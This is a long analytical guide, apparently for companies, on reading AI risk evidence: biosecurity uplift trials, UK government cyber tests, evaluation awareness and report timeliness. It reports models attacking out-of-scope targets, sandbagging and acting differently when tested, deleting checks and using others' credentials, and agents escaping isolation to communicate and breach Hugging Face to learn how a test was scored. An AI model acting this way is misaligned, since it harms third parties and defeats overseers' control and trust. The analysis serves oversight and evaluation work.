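Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might reduce the success rate by about a quarter or raise it to more than two and a half times as high. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. However, the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps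 the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped people get further even if they didn't finish.

Participants' experiences may explain why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture to a model.

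### What the trial means for the precaution

The trial doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. With rates that low, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 64% chance of missing the effect. It also tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI helps trained biologists. Participants with more practice using AI might also have done better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

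The trial also doesn't show that the precaution was needed. Slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with AI than without it, and the interval for the combined estimate is consistent with no effect. The researchers also made the work easier than a real project by providing a fully equipped laboratory and dividing the process into separate tasks. Someone who could complete one of these tasks might still be far from making a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and they still could not after the trial.

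A company can still use the trial to narrow its estimate. Suppose that without AI, the yearly probability that one of its users would cause a biological disaster is 0.002, and that this probability rises in proportion to success in the laboratory. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, the model adds 0.0008 to the probability. At the upper limit of 2.62, it adds about 0.0032. The order of work in the earlier example reverses at an added probability of 0.002, which lies between these two results, so the company can't determine the order from the trial. If the probability without AI were 0.001, the model would add at most about 0.0016, and fraud would come first across the whole interval. The company can't learn from the trial which of these starting values is right, or whether access to a model would lead more people to attempt an attack.

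Multiplying the 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence would be wrong, because some people are better than others at all the tasks, so success at one is not independent of success at the next. For three tasks, multiplying would give a factor of about 2.7, but the same statistical model puts the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The system cards of later models didn't remove the doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic still added safeguards as a precaution when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could use GPT-5 for the last two weeks of the trial, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after it had ended. By early 2026, according to Hong and colleagues, documents from both developers were among those showing strong results on tests of knowledge, but such tests may overstate how much a model helps in a physical laboratory. A higher score in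 a newer card is therefore a reason to repeat the trial with that model, but it isn't evidence of how the trial would turn out.

How much weight the trial deserves also depends on a company's users. The firm with the laboratory chatbot uses an open-weight model, so the trial's models without classifiers are fairly similar to its product. But its customers are laboratory staff, and the trial excluded people with their experience. The firm would learn more from its own small trial, in which trained staff do harmless tasks with and without the chatbot.

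## Comparing company test results with government tests

A government institute may already have tested the model a company uses, and its result can contradict the developer's. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In OpenAI's own test, the model never went beyond its authorised target, but in a UK government test it attacked targets outside its scope in more than a quarter of runs. To interpret such a contradiction, a company has to know how each side set up its test.

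### How the UK institute gets its models

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to test models and depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*.

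This access soon looked less secure. In September the institute wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Narayan announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that people who rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Access was already a concern in 2024, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release.

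The developer also decides which version of the model to supply for testing. It may provide a checkpoint (a saved state of a model still in training) and later release a different version under the same name.

Safeguards can be on or off during a test. The institute deliberately disables developers' cyber classifiers, according to a report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the tests that report covers, it also gave the models access to the open internet. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of them against real people and organisations, though it knew of no real-world harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. A customer usually needs results from tests with safeguards on and off. Tests without classifiers measure what the model can and will do when nothing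 blocks it, while trying to get past active filters shows how well the product's filters hold.

No law sets how long the institute may have with a model before release, so a developer can leave it little time. The detailed rules on who may publish a result and whether the developer can object don't seem to be public. The institute posts some results on its website, and developers describe some outside tests in their system cards. Asked in Parliament which developers had given access, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested. A company that finds no government result for its model therefore can't tell whether the institute found nothing, kept its findings private or never had the model.

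The developer doesn't have to act on the test result. Henry de Zoete, who directs the institute, told a House of Commons committee on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models, and that it can't stop a release even if it thinks the model is dangerous. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) also reports that Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which now oversees the institute, confirmed that the whole regime is voluntary for now.

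Two developers told the committee how they would respond to a warning from the institute or the security services. OpenAI's representative promised to check it immediately and said the company could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if it received convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both also said they don't always control a model that another company hosts. These promises are useful, but the developer still decides what evidence is convincing.

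### Four things to match

Before a company treats two results as agreeing or disagreeing, it should check four things:

1. Did both testers use the same version of the model, with the same safeguards on or off?
2. Did the model have the same tools and the same amount of effort?
3. Did both testers count the same thing as success?
4. Were there enough runs to tell a real difference from luck?

A model's score can depend on how much effort the tester allows, which is easy to overlook when comparing results. Testers often limit effort by tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated network attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows that Anthropic's model was still making progress as it approached that limit. A company that stopped its own test at 10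 million tokens could get a much lower score from the same model. The regulatory news service MLex reports a leading testing institute's warning that evaluations with smaller budgets can cause developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and can distort decisions about its release.

The definition of success can make even one institute's results hard to compare. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on its expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The task set or the way of running it may have changed in between. Anthropic's model looks better if GPT-5.5's score is compared with the April figure, but GPT-5.5 scored higher in the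 later comparison, which is the only one that put both models through the same test.

### What ten attempts can settle

The institute's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from initial exploration of the network to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10.

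It is tempting to say that the newer version was twice as good. The table shows how uncertain the success rates are.

| Model | Completed the attack | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Each interval contains the success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For example, if the April version's true success rate were 7%, it would finish three or more of ten attempts in about one of every 35 to 40 such tests. The calculation assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success and that none affected another.

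The intervals overlap a great deal. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the April version to about 60 in favour of the May version. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so that would take up to 4.2 billion tokens per version, which may explain why testers stop at ten.

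Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better, though the ten runs of The Last Ones can't show by how much. It was the first model to complete the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's tests of many models also support this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that the new models exceeded even the faster trend. Based on that trend alone, a newer version of a leading model would probably be better.

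Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps a model completes. In the table, a model that fails at step 31 and one that fails at step 2 both count as failures, although the first is far more worrying. The April version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

For some decisions, ten attempts are enough. If a company's capability threshold is "the model can take over a small network without help", a single genuine success shows that the model can do it, and the company doesn't need to know whether the success rate is 30% or 60%. An attacker can also try again, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Using the rates at the low and high ends of the April interval, that figure would be about 29% or over 99%, so the exact rate matters more to a company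 that expects to block an attacker after the first few attempts.

Concluding from failures that a model lacks a capability needs more care. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 30%. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation, so the institute declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

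The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. More runs wouldn't make the simulation more realistic. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but said it couldn't be sure about well-defended ones. The results therefore don't justify a company with a good security team recording 30% or 60% in its risk register as the chance that an attack on its network succeeds.

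### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

The Astra results are harder to reconcile because OpenAI and the institute ranked the same two models in opposite orders. OpenAI's figures come from its launch announcement, which the software security company Socket quotes in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The institute published its results on 28 September, and The Next Web reported them in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

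| Tester | What it counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| UK institute | Completing an unrequested attack on targets outside the model's scope | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model's attacks were supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people build into their own products.

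The difference between the two models in the institute's test is probably not due to chance. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that would give both percentages is 48 per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With those counts, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 38 percentage points. It would be wider if many runs used the same few scenarios, because those runs wouldn't be fully independent.

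The definitions of success don't explain the contradiction either, at least for Astra. The institute counts only completed attacks on targets outside the scope, which are one way of going beyond the authorised target. Its narrower definition should give a lower figure, other things being equal, but its figure for Astra is much higher. The cause must be the scenarios, the version, the safeguards or some other test condition.

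The institute counted completed attacks, and a model can fail to complete an attack because it holds back or because it isn't capable enough. Sol is less capable than Astra, so its 6.3% could leave out many failed attempts. A company that wants to know which model is better behaved needs the share of runs in which each one attempted an attack.

OpenAI's launch announcement gave the 0% figure but left out the unfavourable findings. Socket criticises this omission, but notes that the system card describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the institute's percentages, or to have named a safeguard that it changed because of them.

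The 0% and 29.2% results show that Astra can stay within its limits under some conditions but doesn't under others, so I wouldn't average them or pick the more official one. A company that wants to give Astra access to its own code should find out which conditions its product resembles by running the agent with the permissions it will really have and logging every action outside the task.

### When a state test changes a safeguard

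The clearest known cases date from 2025. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post describing changes they had made because of findings by British and American government testers. OpenAI wrote that the US center had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one business day. It also wrote that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports led to fixes. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a general method for getting around its safeguards, and that in response it restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

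These cases are more specific than anything in the companies' frameworks, because each names a finding and a change that followed from it. However, the developers reported these changes themselves, in posts that also make them look cooperative. The government's account is less specific. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute assesses safeguards with companies and suggests improvements, but did not name any that a company had adopted.

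A developer can also hold back a model without a government finding. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the Commons committee in October that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He attributed the decision to OpenAI's own findings.

### Models that recognise a test

Even well-matched company and government tests can agree and both be wrong. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is, whoever runs the test.

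Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 10% of real tasks, but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the company's tests and 80% of the institute's, both will measure a rate of about 2.8%. The company may take this agreement as confirmation, although the true rate is more than three times as high. With 1,000 runs each, both testers would get a narrow interval, about one percentage point either side of 2.8%, that excludes the true rate.

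OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found evidence in 2025 that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. After they trained two models to avoid covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming, the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these mentions from the models' written reasoning and decreased when they added them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that part of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

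OpenAI published a longer account of the problem on 3 December 2026. Its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They notice contradictions in the replies of simulated tools, artificial data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Even simulations built from real, anonymised conversations can contain such clues. A newer model may detect a test that its predecessor did not, so a company that reuses last year's test may be measuring something slightly different.

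The account draws on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a month earlier. They compared how six models obeyed warnings in a safety test with how they behaved in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models expressed the thought that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

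This may be because the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about obeying warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. Still, the study is evidence against assuming that a model which notices a test will always look better than it is, and a company can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every result.

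A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers whether models might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability, either on human instructions or by their own choice. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also thinks models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. This casts doubt on low scores much more than on high ones. Mythos Preview couldn't have finished a 32-step attack without the ability to do it, but a model that fails could be hiding its ability. Agreement between two tests is therefore better evidence when both find a dangerous ability than when both find none.

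The best check is to compare test behaviour with real behaviour, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A company that deploys an agent can do this on a small scale with its own logs, if its customers have agreed. OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors and gives them a lot of computing power to search for failures. These auditors caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the auditors' findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how common a problem is in real use. OpenAI concludes that fixed tests, monitoring of real use and audits together provide better evidence than any one of them.

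### What the Commons committee found missing

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned de Zoete and the developers, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in how the UK deals with AI risks. The second is the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, and the third is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee praises the institute's work but warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or action "when public and company safety assessments differ", as the two Astra results did.

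Developers told a House of Commons select committee that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee also heard evidence that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session that would require developers of high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A significant change to a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. If Parliament passed such a law, a developer that replaced a checkpoint with a much stronger one might no longer be able to rely on the earlier test.

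The committee would give a new regulator, separate from the institute, the power to enforce all this. That separation may help protect the present cooperation, since a developer has less reason to share an embarrassing result with testers who can also ban its product. Not every developer wants such a law. At the October hearing, Anthropic and OpenAI supported at least some binding rules, while Google DeepMind's representative preferred to work on standards and Meta's pointed to existing regulators for particular industries.

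At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. Developers can still refuse the offer. The institute has money for the work. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

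A company that buys access to a model can't make a government test it, but before signing a contract it can ask the developer whether a government institute tested the version on sale, whether the safeguards were on during the test, and what the developer changed afterwards. It can also require the developer to tell it when a new checkpoint replaces the tested one.

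## Keeping decisions current between editions

A company that acts on an external assessment always acts on old evidence. Researchers have to test a model and publish the results before a synthesis report can include them. The report then stops accepting new research at its evidence cut-off and goes through review and editing. After publication, the company still has to read the report, compare it with its own risk register and build whatever it decides is needed. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) drew on research published before December 2025 and came out two months later.

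### How far behind the evidence falls

METR's "time horizon" gives a rough measure of what these delays cost. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled human would need for it, before a model's success rate drops to a chosen level. A model with an 80% horizon of half an hour should succeed at about four in five half-hour tasks. Horizons have grown exponentially, so a short formula gives the effect of a delay:

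factor by which old evidence understates task length = 2^(age of the evidence ÷ doubling time)

Bengio and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. More recent estimates are closer to four months, the figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By early October 2026, even the newest research in the Bengio report was ten months old. Models could by then complete tasks about 2.7 times as long as the evidence suggested if the doubling time is seven months, or about 5.7 times as long if it is four.

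Counting from the cut-off understates the age of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. These figures very probably describe GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and which METR added to its chart in August 2025. The table tracks that result through a hypothetical company that takes three months to decide on a safeguard and five months to build it.

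| Stage | Date | Age of the result | Factor, doubling in 7 months | Factor, doubling in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR publishes the result | August 2025 | 0 months | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence cut-off | End of November 2025 | 4 months | 1.5 | 2 |
| Report appears | February 2026 | 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Company decides | May 2026 | 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Safeguard is ready | October 2026 | 14 months | 4 | 11.3 |

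The company can't make the scientists work faster, but it controls eight of the fourteen months. Halving those eight months would reduce the last factor from 11.3 to 5.7. The company can also plan for the models it expects to have when the safeguard is ready. If the safeguard takes five months to build, a four-month doubling time adds a factor of about 2.4.

### What happened after February

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain News, about six times the half hour that Bengio and colleagues had reported in February. If horizons had doubled every seven months from the report's cut-off, models would have reached that level around June 2027. A company that planned its safeguards around the report's trend would have been about a year late.

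The measurements behind the sixfold rise are not directly comparable, though, because METR changed its tests between them. In January 2026, it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results.

The choice of success rate also matters. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured just after the report's cut-off, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, twice that of GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes. Depending on the rate used, one could have argued in December 2025 that the report was badly out of date or that it was still accurate.

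Even a single time-horizon estimate is very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, a gap equal to about eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

The doubling time may also be changing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If growth in task length sped up by the same amount from a four-month doubling time, ten-month-old evidence would understate current task length by a factor of between 10 and 180. That range is too wide to plan with. The formula can show that a delay matters, but a company that needs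 to know what a model can do now has to find a recent test or run one.

### Longer tasks don't always mean more risk

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and results that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that few of the tasks have a penalty for mistakes and none involves other AI agents. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or cause disasters.

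Developers' data on their own work support part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded without help at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing some of the software that runs finished models. The tasks, and probably the models, differ from METR's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a company that applied "80% success at three hours" to ordinary office work would very likely expect too much.

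The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the gap between such charts and real work is growing. He notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. Still, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, so evidence about real work also goes out of date, even if it shows lower performance to begin with.

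METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and it published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models did much worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Evidence about coding therefore probably goes out of date faster than evidence about work that nobody can check automatically.

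A longer task horizon matters to a company only if the AI's inability to complete long tasks was what prevented the harm. The firm with the laboratory chatbot has little reason to worry about a longer horizon, because its chatbot can't operate equipment. A company that lets an agent work on its code overnight has more reason to worry, since the agent can now get much further before anyone checks its work. Task length was also an obstacle to attacks on company networks, which may take a human expert many hours.

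### Which findings last

Findings that give a number measured on particular models go out of date faster than findings that describe how something goes wrong. The table uses this distinction to sort some findings from the 2026 report and the Second Key Update of November 2025.

| Finding | Ages | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models reliably complete half-hour software tasks | Fast | Any new leading model |
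| Attackers with ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time | Fast | A better safeguard or a new attack |
| Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones | Fast | One strong release on either side |
| Users can get harmful answers by splitting a request into smaller steps | Slowly | Filters that recognise the steps as one request |
| Models exploit loopholes in tests | Slowly | Much better tests or training |
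| Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release | Hardly at all | Nothing in sight |

Older capability findings usually understate what the best models can do now, because those models rarely get worse. But an old estimate of how often attacks get past safeguards may be too high or too low. The Second Key Update reports that the success rate of prompt injection had been falling slightly, but that one study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. A company can't tell from an old success rate whether attacks work more or less often today, so it has to repeat the attack on its own product.

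The laboratory firm can use the gap between open and closed models to estimate roughly when its next check is due. If open-weight models are less than a year behind, the report's findings about the best closed models of late 2025 probably applied to the best open-weight ones by late 2026. The firm could then be selling a model that has the abilities that led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards, but lacks those safeguards.

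The finding about loopholes has held up well. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A weakness that Bengio and colleagues had described four months earlier thus made the capability measurement hard to interpret.

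### When to reopen a decision

A yearly review is enough for findings that change slowly. For the others, a company can decide in advance which events will prompt another review. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Event | What the company checks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A Key Update or a new edition | Every row of the register that cites the old one | One month |
| A government test report on a model it uses | The threshold, test and safeguard for that risk | Two weeks |
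| A serious incident, at any company | Whether the same thing could happen in its own systems | A few days |
| A new model above the level the report assumed | Every decision that relied on that level | Before using the model, or within two weeks if only attackers are likely to use it |

Key Updates come out too rarely for a company to rely on them alone. The first edition's two updates came out on 15 October and 25 November 2025, nine and ten months after the edition itself, and the second edition still had none by early October 2026. A company that waited for one would have missed both the spring's new models and the July incident.

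The last row of the table works only if the company has written the assumed level next to its decision, for example "assumes that models reliably complete half-hour tasks". The company also needs to set a margin above that level, because measurements are so uncertain. METR added six models to its chart between 4 February and 8 May 2026, and a company that reacted to every small increase might have reopened the same decision six times. With a fourfold margin, it would wait for a model with an 80% horizon of two hours, a level that Mythos Preview easily passed.

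Which model to watch depends on the risk. A bank worried about hackers has to follow the best model a criminal could use, whereas a company worried about misuse of its own chatbot can focus on the model behind it. METR's chart isn't enough for either, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation and skips some models. The chart also had no logged update between 8 May and 6 October 2026. A company could fill part of the gap by running the same small set of its own tests on every new model.

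### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, five months after the international report appeared. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. METR investigated, and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

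In the February report, Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, which gave companies a reason to check how well they isolated their test systems. But they also wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The incident doesn't strictly contradict this, because the report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI was able to contain the agents. Still, anyone who had taken the statement to mean that agents can't get out of a test would have been wrong by July.

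OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The incident may not have been the only reason for these pauses, since OpenAI had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

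The link is clearer for OpenAI's research staff. The time they spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, and OpenAI writes that growth "picked up significantly following our response to the Hugging Face incident". Part of the 77% came before July, and more research hours do not by themselves improve safeguards. But OpenAI names the event that preceded the faster growth, and companies almost never name an external assessment in this way.

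On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. The breaches are the most likely reason for the halt, since they happened during tests. Neither company is known to have cited the international report as a reason for any of these changes.

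Other companies that test agents could have reacted in stages. After 20 July, they knew enough to check whether their own test systems could reach the internet. Five weeks later, METR's account gave them a reason to look for hidden communication between agents. The UN panel's brief, which came nine weeks after OpenAI's discovery, could help them revise their registers but was much too late for the first check.

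### Following the news instead of the evidence

Frequent reviews can lead a company to react to the news. Journalists report dramatic events, but a single incident doesn't show how often something happens. Early figures can also mislead. In the November study of Anthropic, METR saw informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast. Even that figure is hard for outsiders to check because, according to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A company that rewrote its thresholds after reading about either number would be relying on a figure it couldn't verify.

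Companies should set a lower standard for opening a review than for changing a decision. A news report can be enough to open a review, but a company should require a test result, a technical report or a confirmed weakness in its own systems before making a permanent change. Until it has such evidence, it can use a temporary measure with an end date, much as OpenAI paused training for two weeks.

Reviews of this kind needn't take much time. Suppose a company opens twelve a year, each takes two working days, and only three lead to a change. The company would spend 24 working days on reviews. With a single annual review, it would have found those three problems about six months later on average. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have grown to 2.8 times its earlier level during that delay.

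The objection is stronger when a company wants to relax a safeguard or raise a threshold. If it can do so after any reassuring headline, its published commitments mean very little. A company should need more evidence to loosen a rule than to tighten one temporarily. Tests also need some stability, because a company that replaces its test after every incident can't tell whether different results come from a change in the model or in the test. It can avoid this problem by running both the old and new tests on at least one model before retiring the old test.

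## How alignment with a report differs from legal compliance

A company can't comply with the *International AI Safety Report*, because the report makes no recommendations. What the company can truthfully claim is alignment with the report, meaning that its practice agrees with particular findings. (In AI research the same word refers to whether a model's behaviour matches human intentions.)

| | Alignment with a report | Compliance with a law |
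|---|---|---|
| Who sets the content? | The company, which picks the findings it acts on | A legislature, though it may let companies fill in the details |
| Who checks? | Nobody, unless the company invites someone | An authority, such as the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general |
| What proof does it take? | Whatever the company thinks readers will accept | The documents the law prescribes |
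| What follows from failure? | Criticism and lost trust | Fines or a lawsuit |
| Can the company withdraw? | At any time | Only by leaving the market or falling outside the law's scope |

A frontier safety framework starts as a voluntary promise, but a law can require the company to keep that promise while the framework is in effect.

### A pledge that Anthropic withdrew

A company can easily withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did when it revised its policy in February 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

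In version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

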